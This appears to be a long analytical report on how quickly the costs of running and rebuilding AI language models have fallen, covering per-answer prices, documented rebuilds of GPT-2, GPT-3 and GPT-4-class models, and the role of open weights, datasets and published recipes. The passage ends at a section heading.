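Suppose an older model charges $10 per million tokens and answers a question in 2,000 tokens, so the answer costs 2 cents. A newer reasoning model charges $1 per million but writes 16,000 tokens, so its answer costs 1.6 cents. The price per token has fallen by 90%, but the price per answer has fallen by only 20%. If the newer model had written more than 20,000 tokens, its answer would have cost more than the older model's.

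Accuracy also affects the comparison. If the older model gets 40% of such questions right and the newer one 80%, each correct answer costs 5 cents with the older model and 2 cents with the newer one. The cost per correct answer therefore falls by a factor of 2.5, much less than the tenfold fall in the token price.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured the cost of whole tests in this way. They multiplied the tokens each model used by the lowest price any provider charged at the time, with prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They then fitted the equation

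log(*price*) = β₀ + β₁ logit(*score*) + β₂*t*

where *price* is the cost of running the test, *t* is time in years and logit(*score*) = ln(*score*/(1 − *score*)), which spreads out scores near 0% and 100%. At a fixed score, the price falls by a factor of exp(−β₂) each year. Their main estimates exclude any model that an earlier one had already beaten on both score and price.

MIT researchers found that the price of achieving a fixed score fell about 5- to 10-fold a year. To estimate how much of this came from better methods, they looked separately at open-weight models, which any company can host, so competition should keep their prices close to cost. They attributed the difference between the overall fall and the open-weight fall to competition, and then removed the hardware trend.

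| Yearly fall in price for a fixed score | Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | Competition mathematics (AIME) |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |
| Open-weight models | 4.6-fold | 4.7-fold |
| Difference, credited to competition | 1.2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Remainder, credited to better methods | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |

The remainder is about threefold on both tests, so better methods contributed more than either hardware or competition. The researchers seem to have removed slightly too much for hardware. They treated Epoch AI's 30% as a fall in cost (a 1.43-fold improvement), but Epoch AI describes it as a gain in performance per dollar (1.3-fold). Correcting this would raise the remainder to about 3.5-fold.

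A bigger concern is that the rate depends heavily on which models are included. For all open-weight models on the science test, including those that were never good value, the price fell only 1.2-fold a year, and the 90% interval includes a price rise. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that developers of the poor-value models were aiming for something else, such as speed. On the science test, the rate also varied with the score, from 1.7-fold a year for the weakest group of models to 31-fold for the strongest. For software engineering, they had only 13 data points, too few to rule out that the price stayed flat.

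*The plunging price of thought* puts the average price decline at 13-fold a year since 2023, across five tests of mathematics, science and games. Its most striking example is the price of scoring about 81% on GPQA Diamond. Pplware reports that OpenAI's o3 reached that score at 30 cents a question and that GPT-5.6 Luna matched it less than 18 months later for 0.04 cents, a 725-fold fall. That is at least 80-fold a year, far above the study's average. Like the MIT estimates, that average applies to customers who always switch to the cheapest adequate model, which few do.

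Part of the fall in cost comes from models that need fewer tokens to reach the same score. On a set of hard mathematics problems, o4-mini used 43 million tokens at a high reasoning setting to score about 27%, according to gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026). Eight months later, GPT-5.2 got the same score at a low setting with 5 million. Studies that track only the price per token miss both this saving and the extra tokens that reasoning models use.

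Zhu also tried to estimate how the price per completed task changes over time, but the direction of the result depends on the time window. The price rises by about 36% a year in the series starting in April 2025, more than doubles each year in the one starting in September 2025, and falls by about 38% a year in the one starting in March 2026. None of these trends is distinguishable from zero. The series cover different periods because two of the methods need several months of data before producing a first estimate.

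The token counts are the main weakness. They come from measurements made in July or August 2026, which Zhu applied to every earlier month, so the series can't show any change in how many tokens a model used. They also cover only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Epoch AI's study. Zhu has withdrawn the per-task result in the paper's first version, and the revised results neither confirm nor contradict the 13-fold decline.

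### The best model costs more to run

Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the record-holding model rose 3- to 18-fold a year, even as the cost of reaching any fixed score fell. These figures come from only a handful of record-holders per test. In an extreme case from late 2024, OpenAI's o3 cost about $3,000 per task at its highest setting on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. On the science test, scores improved about half as fast once the researchers held the cost of running the models constant. Holding that cost constant made much less difference in mathematics and software engineering.

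Some of the extra cost arises because, as Epoch AI notes, harder tasks often take more steps, and reinforcement learning doesn't seem to reduce the number of steps much. But cost doesn't seem to have held back progress on practical work so far. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimated the length of the longest tasks that models could complete in at least half of attempts for a small fraction of what a person would cost. That length doubled about every three months.

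### What a follower saves and still pays

The more people use a follower's model, the sooner its spending on inference overtakes its spending on training. At 1.6 cents a task, as in the example above, the $5.6 million for DeepSeek-V3's final training run would pay for 350 million tasks. Ten million people making one such request a day would use up that sum in five weeks. A research group that needs only a few thousand answers would pay less than $100.

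Inference also adds to the cost of training. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at each problem, so cheaper inference helps a follower train its own reasoning model even before it has customers.

A follower that runs its own model benefits from only part of the fall in prices. If the MIT breakdown is right, the price of achieving a given mathematics score fell 11.7-fold a year, while the cost of providing it fell only about 4.7-fold, and lower sellers' margins account for the rest. A follower that enters the market a year late has lower costs than the leader had, but it also has to sell at the lower price.

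## What it has cost to rebuild earlier models

Token prices show what it costs to use an old level of capability. For what it costs to create that level again, the best evidence comes from the few developers who have matched an earlier model and published the bill. Each case gives two costs and two dates, and so an implied yearly fall:

*yearly fall* = (*first cost* / *later cost*)^(1/*years between them*)

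A 100-fold fall in cost over four years, for example, is a 3.2-fold fall per year. The calculated rate also depends on who estimated the first cost, what hardware the later developer used and which test showed the two models to be equal.

### GPT-2

OpenAI trained GPT-2, a model with about 1.5 billion parameters, in 2019. Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who has since rebuilt the model several times, estimates that the original training run cost about $43,000, based on 168 hours on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips at $8 per chip-hour (quoted in Willison, 2026).

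In July 2024, Karpathy trained a full-size GPT-2 with llm.c, his own stripped-down training program. Training took 24 hours on an eight-chip Nvidia H100 server rented at $28 an hour (Tom's Hardware, *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672*). He warned that his evaluations were not comprehensive (Best of AI, *Let's reproduce GPT-2 (1.6B)*, 2024).

His next project, nanochat, quickly lowered the cost. Willison (2025) reported in *nanochat* that 12 hours on the same kind of server, at about $24 an hour, produced a model slightly better than GPT-2 in October 2025. That run cost about $288. By the end of January 2026, Karpathy needed 3.04 hours and about $73. A February record listed by nanochat took 2.76 hours and cost about $66.

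The 2026 records use CORE, a combined score from 22 evaluations. The original GPT-2 scores 0.2565, and nanochat's *Leaderboard* ranks runs by how long they take to beat that. Under the rules, changes should also work on models of several sizes, which makes it harder to win by tuning one model to the test.

The cost of training a model to GPT-2's level fell from $43,000 to $73 in seven years, a 600-fold drop, or 2.5-fold a year. In nanochat's *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100*, Karpathy credits better chips, software, algorithms and data, and says he thinks the figure is an underestimate. The llm.c and nanochat runs used the same kind of server, so comparing them removes most of the hardware effect. Training time fell from 24 hours with llm.c to 3.04 hours with nanochat in just over 18 months, nearly fourfold a year, though the two runs were evaluated with different tests.

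The fall has been faster in a contest to train a smaller version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, to a fixed loss on eight H100s. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, counts 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, or about 6.6-fold a year. METR warns that training a model this small is probably very different from training one with 100 billion parameters. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a post by one of the researchers behind *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, calls the contest valuable because its records are so well documented, but says it suffers from benchmark hacking.

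### GPT-3

The usual estimate of GPT-3's training cost, $4.6 million, came from outside OpenAI. In *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model*, Chuan Li calculated in 2020 that training it would take 355 years on a single Nvidia V100 chip, and multiplied that time by the lowest cloud price he could find.

In September 2022, the company MosaicML advertised "GPT-3 quality" for under $500,000 in *Mosaic LLMs*, a post by Abhi Venigalla and Linden Li. This was the price of a service, not the cost of a finished model. The offer was plausible, since MosaicML later released a 30-billion-parameter model that Databricks' *MPT-30B* describes as better than GPT-3.

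A much cheaper attempt followed in *CloverLM* (Schultheis, Vlassis and colleagues, 2026). They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on about 310 billion tokens in eight days, using one server with eight Nvidia B300 chips. Most of the arithmetic used 4-bit numbers, which are less precise but faster to process. Their conference abstract, *Speedrunning GPT3*, puts the main run at about 1,600 chip-hours. That cost $10,000 at ordinary rates, or $5,600 on spot instances, which are cheaper because the cloud company can take them back at any time.

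CloverLM is nearly as good as GPT-3 at picking the right answer from a list but much worse at producing one itself. Across four multiple-choice tests, it averages 68.9 and GPT-3 averages 70.0. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, CloverLM gets 61.1% and GPT-3 gets 76.2%. On a set of factual questions that the models have to answer in their own words, the scores are 7.8% and 14.6%. Schultheis and colleagues warn that the makers of CloverLM's training data chose the mixture using benchmark scores, which may have inflated the multiple-choice results.

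The saving between GPT-3 and CloverLM can be roughly divided into using less compute and paying less for each operation. By the 6*ND* approximation, GPT-3's 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens required 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. CloverLM took about 7.5 × 10^21, or 42 times less. The cost at ordinary rates fell 460-fold, so each operation became about 11 times cheaper, partly because of the 4-bit arithmetic. Spread over six years, the compute needed fell 1.9-fold a year and the price per operation 1.5-fold. That annual fall in compute is far below the 10- to 20-fold that Ho, Shah and Scher favour for recent models.

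### GPT-4 and o1

The original cost of GPT-4 is known even less precisely. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, puts it at $50–100 million. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that training the company's foundation models had cost "much more" than $100 million, according to TechSpot's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K*.

In December 2024, the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* put the cost of the model's final training run at $5.6 million, based on 2.8 million chip-hours at an assumed rent of $2 each. Pre-training accounted for 96% of the total. Some people doubted these numbers, but the chip-hours are plausible, since *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general scaling formulas to predict about 2.5 million for a model like V3.

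DeepSeek reported that V3 performed comparably to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, so V3 was probably better than the original GPT-4 from 2023, which DeepSeek didn't include in its comparison. Training a model that only matched the original GPT-4 should have cost less.

DeepSeek's R1, from January 2025, reasoned about as well as OpenAI's o1, according to *LLMs4All*. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that DeepSeek later said training R1 had cost $294,000, on top of the roughly $6 million for V3. TechSpot describes the run as 80 hours on 512 chips. At $2 per chip per hour, that comes to about $82,000, so the $294,000 presumably covers other stages as well. That figure is the cost of teaching an existing model to reason, so a follower without a model like V3 would also have to pay to train one.

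The two DeepSeek cost figures are also hard to separate. DeepSeek built R1 on V3's base model, but trained the finished V3 on outputs from an R1-series model. V3's figure includes $10,000 for 5,000 chip-hours of post-training, but nothing for training that R1-series model.

### A small model on gaming chips

The best-documented rebuild of 2026 had a more modest target, Qwen2-1.5B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba released in 2024. Luo, Cui and colleagues (*Puro-2B*, 2026) trained models with 2 billion parameters on RTX 5090s, Nvidia chips for gaming PCs, and published their data, code, weights and chip-hours. The cheaper model took 14,262 chip-hours and cost $4,370, while the best one took 22,514 chip-hours and cost $6,890.

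The cheaper model averages 55.5 over 15 tests, narrowly ahead of Qwen2-1.5B at 55.1, though Qwen2 is still ahead on mathematics and coding. Luo and colleagues say their best model "approaches" the newer Qwen2.5-1.5B. It scores 57.8 to Qwen2.5's 60.7, which puts it about halfway between the two Qwen models.

Part of the best model's gain came from placing better data later in training and from averaging several late versions of the model. Reaching the same score with ordinary training would have cost $16,550, according to Luo and colleagues' cost curve. They acknowledge that some of the later data may have contained test questions, although the advantage persisted after further training.

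Alibaba didn't publish what Qwen2-1.5B cost, so that pair can't be used to calculate how fast costs fell. But Luo and colleagues estimate that Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, from September 2024, cost over $1.5 million. It averages 52.2 on the same tests. The cheaper Puro-2B came 23 months later, scores higher and cost about 1/340 as much.

### The implied yearly falls

| Original | Rebuild | First cost | Later cost | Test | Yearly fall |
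|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | llm.c, July 2024 | $43,000 | $672 | A few evaluations | 2.2-fold |
| GPT-2, February 2019 | nanochat, January 2026 | $43,000 | $73 | CORE | 2.5-fold |
| GPT-3, mid-2020 | MosaicML's offer, September 2022 | $4.6 million | Under $500,000 | Seller's claim | At least 2.6-fold |
| GPT-3, mid-2020 | CloverLM, 2026 | $4.6 million | $10,000 | Four multiple-choice tests, nearly equal | 2.8-fold |
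| GPT-4, March 2023 | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | $50–100 million | $5.6 million | Comparison with 2024 models | 3.5- to 5.2-fold |
| Llama-3.2-3B, September 2024 | Puro-2B, August 2026 | Over $1.5 million | $4,370 | Average of 15 tests | 21-fold |
| o1, late 2024 | R1, January 2025 | Unknown | $294,000 plus V3 | Reasoning tests | Unknown |

These rates cover the whole cost of a run, including cheaper hardware, so they should be higher than estimates for compute alone, but most are lower. One possible reason is that training in reasoning doesn't help much in matching models as old as GPT-2 and GPT-3. Small runs also gain less from methods whose value grows with scale. The 21-fold figure is higher, but it comes from a single pair of small models, and Meta wasn't trying to reach that average score as cheaply as possible.

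Uncertainty about the first cost affects the yearly rate of decline less when the interval is long. *The Cost of Training NLP Models* (2020) gives $80,000 to $1.6 million for a model of GPT-2's size. If those figures replace Karpathy's $43,000, the fall to nanochat's $73 is 2.7- to 4.2-fold a year, even though the highest estimate is 37 times his. For GPT-4, the interval is only 21 months, so halving the first cost lowers the rate from 5.2-fold to 3.5-fold a year. Doubling the assumed rental price of DeepSeek's chips has the same effect.

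The two prices being compared should also be of the same kind, either ordinary or spot. A reply in a Reddit thread, *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model Explained*, puts GPT-3 at about $2.8 million on the spot instances of 2020. Comparing that with CloverLM's spot price of $5,600 gives a fall of 2.8-fold a year, the same as comparing the two ordinary prices. Dividing GPT-3's ordinary price by CloverLM's spot price gives 3.1-fold, but only because it mixes the two kinds of price. The error could be larger for nanochat, since gu-log's *Karpathy Trained GPT-2 for Just $72* (2026) reports that the run costs only about $20 on spot instances.

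Hardware makes a large difference to the Puro-2B result. Luo and colleagues price an RTX 5090, a gaming chip, at $0.31 an hour and an H200, a data-centre chip, at $4. The H200 is faster, but the RTX 5090 offers about 2.7 times as much peak computation per dollar. If Puro-2B's computation were priced at H200 rates, the fall in cost from Llama-3.2-3B would be about 12-fold a year. The choice of original model matters just as much. Replacing Llama-3.2-3B with OLMoE, an open model from January 2025 that Luo and colleagues price at $200,000, gives a fall of 11-fold a year.

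A rate of cost decline can be calculated only if the cheaper model matches the earlier one, and that can depend on the test. Puro-2B, the cheaper model, scores 54.8 on the multiple-choice exam MMLU, below Llama-3.2-3B's 57.6, so the rebuild failed on that test. There is also no rate for CloverLM on factual questions, because it never reached GPT-3's level.

A badly chosen pair of models can give almost any rate of decline. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares DeepSeek-V3 with Llama 3.1 405B, which used 11 times as many chip-hours for comparable or worse performance. Meta had released its model only five months earlier, so extrapolating to a full year would give a fall in chip-hours of about 320-fold. But the comparison shows only that DeepSeek trained far more efficiently than Meta did in the same year.

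### What the bills leave out

All the later costs in the table cover only final training runs, and MosaicML's is the price it offered for one. DeepSeek's report says the $5.6 million for V3 excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". V3 also relied on two designs that DeepSeek had tested in its previous model, V2, whose cost isn't included either. For R1, DeepSeek acknowledged using older A100 chips in early experiments with smaller models.

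Luo and colleagues list more exclusions for Puro-2B: data collection and preparation, trial models, failed runs, post-training, evaluation, the researchers' labour, storage, networking and ordinary processors. They did much of this work themselves, such as training a small test model on each candidate slice of data to see which slices were worth using. A team can skip most of that work if it repeats the published recipe, but not if it wants a different model. The rebuilders also used, for free, public datasets that other groups had paid to make.

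The cost of owned hardware is easy to underestimate. The figure of $0.31 an hour for an RTX 5090 spreads the purchase price and electricity over five years, because Nvidia's licence terms mean that few companies rent these chips out publicly. Puro-2B used up to 96 of them, in 12 servers that each cost about $1,763 a month by this calculation, or nearly $1.3 million in total over five years. The $6,890 covers only two and a half weeks' use of the cluster, and a lab that owns one gets that price only if it keeps the cluster busy the rest of the time. An investment firm supplied the computing power for Puro-2B.

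The same applies to DeepSeek on a larger scale. V3 trained on 2,048 chips for about two months. At $2 an hour each, those chips would cost $36 million for a full year, so if DeepSeek spent the other ten months on research, the final run was less than a sixth of the computing bill. OpenAI's final runs took about a tenth of its research compute in 2024, and the same share would put DeepSeek's total at $56 million. Both totals are guesses and exclude salaries, but they fall within the range of outside estimates, which run from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*.

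Leaving out research costs doesn't necessarily distort the yearly fall. The original costs for GPT-2 and GPT-3 are also for single runs at rental prices, so those comparisons omit roughly the same things on both sides. The GPT-4 comparison is less reliable because Altman didn't explain what his figure covered. If it included experiments and the $5.6 million doesn't, some of the apparent fall comes from the two figures covering different things. And if V3 cost several hundred million dollars in all, comparing that total with the price of a single GPT-4 run wouldn't show that costs went up.

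A single documented rebuild proves that someone reached a certain score for a certain sum, given the data, chips and knowledge they had. Anyone with the published code can check the result. Karpathy, CloverLM's makers, and Luo and colleagues have all released their code. DeepSeek released V3's weights and a detailed report but not the training data, so outsiders can't rerun the training.

These cases are a poor guide to a general rate because they aren't a random sample. People publish a rebuild when it is surprisingly cheap, and they tend to pick a famous or expensive original. Failed attempts mostly stay private. The cases can also understate the savings, since Karpathy's hobby project isn't necessarily the cheapest way to match GPT-2. The most recent models that rebuilds in the table have matched at large scale are GPT-4o and o1, both from 2024. No public figure exists for the cost of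 matching the frontier models of 2026.

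## Open weights, public datasets and published recipes

The rebuilds were cheap partly because their makers started from work that others had paid for and released for free. A follower that downloads a model's weights (its trained parameters) avoids the cost of pre-training. Public datasets save it the work of collecting and filtering text. Published recipes describe a model's design, settings and training steps, so the follower can skip many of the failed experiments that went into developing them.

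Open-weight models often come with a technical report, but few releases are fully open source, with training data and code as well. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe required by the usual definition of open source.

### What a free base model is worth

A developer that trains from scratch pays for pre-training, *B*, and for any further training, *F*. One that downloads a base model pays only *F*, so the share of the bill it saves is:

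*share saved* = *B* / (*B* + *F*)

Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot, uses 32 billion parameters for each token. Moonshot reports about 30 trillion tokens of pre-training in total, which comes to 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP by the 6*ND* approximation. That much compute would cost about $10 million at DeepSeek-V3's cost per operation. The table shows how much downloading the weights saves for different amounts of further training.

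| Further training | Total from scratch | Total from the download | Share saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $10.01 million | $10,000 | 99.9% |
| $1 million | $11 million | $1 million | 91% |
| $30 million | $40 million | $30 million | 25% |
| $57 million | $67 million | $57 million | 15% |

Most people who adapt an open model do very little further training. A common method called LoRA leaves the downloaded parameters unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* says this can fit a general model to a specialised task in hours on one high-end chip. Almost all the value of these users' finished models comes from the base model, while a company that spends $57 million of its own makes only a modest saving by starting from one.

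The $10 million covers only the final run. If that run used about a tenth of Moonshot's research compute, as final runs did at OpenAI in 2024, downloading the weights saves roughly $100 million of computing. But a follower starting from scratch could skip some of that research by reading what Moonshot and DeepSeek have published.

### Which models people build on

In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 open models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. They counted a model as a derivative if it named one of these as its parent and had more than five downloads, excluding copies that only repackage a model for home computers. The French company Mistral led at the end of 2023 with 57% of new derivatives. Meta's Llama peaked at 44% in August 2024. Alibaba's Qwen rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, when Llama's share was down to 11%.

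The table combines those shares with two counts from Hugging Face. The mid-2025 count is from Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem*, and Constellation Research quotes the August 2026 count. The last column gives Lambert and Brand's May 2026 download figures for each family's most popular model with over 250 billion parameters.

| Base | Derivatives, mid-2025 | Derivatives, August 2026 | Share of new derivatives, February 2026 | Downloads of top large model |
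|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen (Alibaba) | Over 113,000 | 151,448 | 69% | 3.8 million |
| Llama (Meta) | 27,000 | About 32,000 | 11% | 20.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 6,000 | No figure | No figure | 24.8 million |
| Kimi (Moonshot) | No figure | No figure | No figure | 11.7 million |
| GLM (Z.ai) | No figure | No figure | No figure | 7.9 million |

The totals for Qwen derivatives are approximate. Hugging Face says people added 180 to 210 a day in the first seven months of 2026, or about 40,000 in all. Subtracting these from the August total leaves around 110,000 at the end of 2025. That is fewer than the mid-2025 count, so the August and mid-2025 counts probably follow different rules. Fortune (2026) reports Alibaba's own figure as over 300,000.

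Qwen leads because most people fine-tune small models. In February 2026, six Qwen3 models with 8 billion parameters or fewer had as many downloads as six rival organisations combined. Kimi K2.5, by contrast, has over a trillion parameters, and few hobbyists could load it. Developers also build on each other's models. One of the most popular mid-sized models, with 24.7 million downloads, is a Qwen model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's outputs.

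A count of derivatives gives a weekend experiment the same weight as a product that cost millions. It also misses products that their makers never upload, including the best-known commercial model built on Kimi.

### Cursor's Composer

In March 2026 Cursor, which makes a popular programming tool, launched a coding model called Composer 2 without mentioning that it was built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Moonshot employees found out by examining the model, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026), and a Cursor co-founder then admitted that the omission was "a miss".

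The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes what the company added. It continued Kimi's pre-training on a large dataset of mostly code, then used reinforcement learning on programming tasks in a close copy of the Cursor tool. These are the scores when Cursor ran all three models itself:

| Test | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | 61.3 | 63.9 |
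| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 61.7 | 66.5 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.7 | 76.8 |

The largest gain is on CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' work and uses the same tools as Composer's training. On SWE-bench Multilingual, where models fix bugs in public code, Moonshot reports 73.0 for Kimi K2.5 with its own setup, almost as high as Composer's score. The gain on Terminal-Bench is more convincing, since Moonshot reports only 50.8 for Kimi K2.5 there.

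Cursor has not published its training costs, but it has disclosed the base model's share of the compute. An executive told users that about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 came from Kimi, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). The Decoder reports this as a quarter of the pre-training, which would make Kimi's share of the total even smaller. Composer 2.5 starts from the same Kimi checkpoint, and 85% of its compute budget went to additional training, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*.

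If Kimi accounts for the rest of the compute in each case, Cursor used about three times as much compute as the base model on Composer 2 and nearly six times as much on Composer 2.5. That compute would cost roughly $30 million and $57 million, respectively (the last two rows of the first table). The actual costs could be higher, because reinforcement learning often uses chips less efficiently than pre-training. So Cursor avoided a pre-training run but still did most of the computing for its models itself.

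### The same model on different data

The value of a better dataset is easier to measure, because researchers can train the same model on two datasets and compare the results. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) did this in *The FineWeb Datasets*. They cleaned 96 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, into a dataset of 15 trillion tokens. To make a stricter version, FineWeb-Edu, they had an open-weight Llama model rate several hundred thousand pages for educational value. They then trained a small classifier to imitate the ratings and used it to filter the dataset down to 1.3 trillion tokens.

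"The FineWeb Datasets" compares two public collections of web text, FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu, the second of which is filtered more strictly for educational content. It tests them with identical models of just under 2 billion parameters, each trained on 350 billion tokens from one of the collections. The stricter filter raised accuracy on the multiple-choice exam MMLU from 33% to 37%, and on a set of school science questions from 46% to 57%. The filtering experiments took an estimated 80,000 chip-hours, or $160,000 at $2 an hour. Anyone who downloads the dataset benefits from those experiments for free.

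*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) ran this kind of comparison as a contest. It supplied 240 trillion tokens of raw web text, fixed training code and a fixed set of tests, so entrants could change only the data. The paper's own filter favoured text that resembled answers to instructions or popular explanations from a Reddit forum. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 280 billion tokens from the paper's dataset scored 50.8% on MMLU, against 37.3% for the same model trained on FineWeb-Edu.

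The size of the gap again depends on the test. On CORE, the combined score that nanochat also uses, it was much smaller, at 48.9 against 41.9. A filter that prefers question-and-answer text may help particularly with exams. The dataset still scored higher on both measures, with no more compute and no change to the model.

Someone also has to store and deliver all this data. Ai2, a non-profit research institute, publishes its training data along with its weights. In August it announced that Hugging Face would roughly triple Ai2's storage to nearly two petabytes and stop limiting its download traffic (Ai2, 2026).

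### Recipes and dead ends

Ai2 also ran something close to a controlled test of a published recipe. In *Tulu 3* (2024), Lambert, Morrison and colleagues did their own post-training on the base versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, so they could compare their results with Meta's finished models. They fine-tuned on example answers, then trained on pairs of better and worse answers, and then used reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions. The smaller model averaged 64.8 across their tests, against 62.2 for Meta's version, and the larger one averaged 76.0, against 73.4.

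Ai2 chose the tests. It also used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write some of the training examples, so the recipe partly depends on distillation. But it released the data and code for every step, and later used the same recipe on its own OLMo models. A follower can therefore get slightly better post-training than Meta's without Meta's research.

The OLMo project does the same for pre-training. Its reports cover problems that companies usually keep to themselves, such as sudden jumps in the loss during training, which Ai2 traced partly to repeated text in the data and partly to how it set the model's starting parameters. Ai2's *Olmo 3* report (2025) puts the final training of its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model at 56 days on 1,024 chips, or about $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. A developer following the recipe would spend a similar amount on computing but would pay for far fewer failures.

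Company reports are less complete, but can be useful in the same way. In its report on Composer 2, Cursor says that a standard way of scaling 4-bit numbers made its reinforcement learning fail, and that a faster kind of division made it fail after about a hundred steps. Readers can avoid both mistakes. Cursor itself adapted its reinforcement learning from a method DeepSeek published, with a correction from another group, and its training software uses DeepSeek's free communication library. Cursor keeps its additional training data private, as *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* notes, so nobody else can repeat the whole process.

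The largest developers disclose less than they used to. Their average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic project that rates companies on what they disclose, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, though part of the fall may come from changes to the questions.

### How much the base limits later training

A weak base model can limit a follower's results even after further training. Cursor tested this by continuing the pre-training of a small Qwen model with three different amounts of compute, then giving each version the same reinforcement learning. The versions that had become better at predicting code also earned higher rewards, so reinforcement learning did not erase their advantage.

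It is less clear whether the base model sets a hard limit. Yue and colleagues' experiments suggested that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. But as Cursor trained Composer 2 with reinforcement learning, the model improved both on average and when Cursor counted only the best of several attempts, which suggests that it was learning to solve new problems. Cursor trained for much longer than most academic groups can afford, which might explain the difference. However, Cursor tested its own product and published only curves, so other groups need to repeat the result.

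A follower can't easily change a downloaded model's size or basic design. If the model is too small for the task, the follower has to wait for a bigger one or train its own.

### Licences and withheld weights

Licences have been a minor obstacle so far. Willison (2025) reported that Qwen's new models used the Apache 2 licence and Z.ai's the MIT licence, both of which allow almost any commercial use. Kimi K2 had a modified MIT licence that did not meet the usual open-source definition. It requires large commercial users to display Kimi's name, and VibecodedThis' *Cursor's Composer 2 Is Built on Kimi K2.5* gives the threshold as $20 million in monthly revenue. Cursor's parent company was earning about $167 million a month. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), Moonshot nevertheless congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor had access through an authorised partnership with a hosting company.

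A more serious risk is that the next model's weights are never released. Alibaba, the source of most base models, began withholding the weights of its best language models in September 2025 with Qwen3-Max. Jordamøn (2026) reports that the company launched three closed models within three days in spring 2026, including Qwen3.5-Omni and Qwen3.6-Plus. Qwen3.6-Max-Preview and Qwen3.7-Max are also closed, according to *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*, while Alibaba released the weights of the less capable Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. VentureBeat points to the cost of training such models and the departure of several Qwen team leaders.

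Other developers have announced open models without delivering them on time. Mozilla's 1 September ranking of leading models has a separate label for weights that a developer has promised but not released.

This matters little to most people who build on Qwen, because they use the small models that Alibaba still gives away. Followers who want a large model to build on have so far found one elsewhere. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists GLM-5, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 among the year's main open releases. By December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 93 days behind the closed frontier, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026).

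A developer cannot easily take back weights that people have already downloaded under a permissive licence. If developers stopped releasing large open models tomorrow, followers could keep building on today's models, though these would gradually fall behind the frontier. Governments could also end such releases. Mozilla says the US government considered a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

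### Who gains from openness

One view is that openness helps followers catch up. Cursor's Composer 2 came within a few points of GPT-5.4 on Cursor's own test, though Cursor had not pre-trained the base model, and it sold for a tenth of the price of Claude Opus 4.6. The opposing argument is that the leaders can read the same reports and have far more compute to apply what they learn.

How much the leader's advantage shrinks depends on what the developer releases. Free weights add a fixed amount to a follower's resources, whereas a better method multiplies everyone's. Suppose a leader has $1 billion to spend and a follower has $30 million. A free base model worth $10 million doesn't help the leader, which already has a better one, but it gives the follower the equivalent of $40 million. The leader's advantage shrinks from 33-fold to 25-fold. Against a follower with $100,000, it shrinks from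 10,000-fold to about 100-fold.

A published method doesn't narrow the gap the way open weights do, and can widen it if the method works better at larger scale. Public datasets probably narrow the gap less than open weights but more than published methods, since a leader can use them too but usually has better data of its own.

This calculation assumes that the leader didn't already know the method. If the leader had discovered it and kept it secret, publication helps only the followers. Outsiders can't tell how often that happens, because closed developers rarely say which methods they use. That secrecy also makes the exchange one-sided, since OpenAI can study DeepSeek's reports in detail but publishes little for DeepSeek to study.

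Methods spread quickly among the companies that do publish. Moonshot based Kimi K2's design closely on DeepSeek-V3's, and Cursor then built on Kimi, so the design reached a third company's product within 15 months of DeepSeek's report. Moonshot and Cursor each avoided repeating some of the research that the previous company had paid for.

Free weights may next benefit a much richer developer. Cursor says in *Introducing Composer 2.5* that it is now training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, using ten times as much total compute. Cursor learned much of what it knows about large-scale training by working on Moonshot's free weights, and it now has access to a data centre with computing power equivalent to a million H100 chips, where it can apply those lessons.

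## How far followers have trailed, and whether the lag is shrinking

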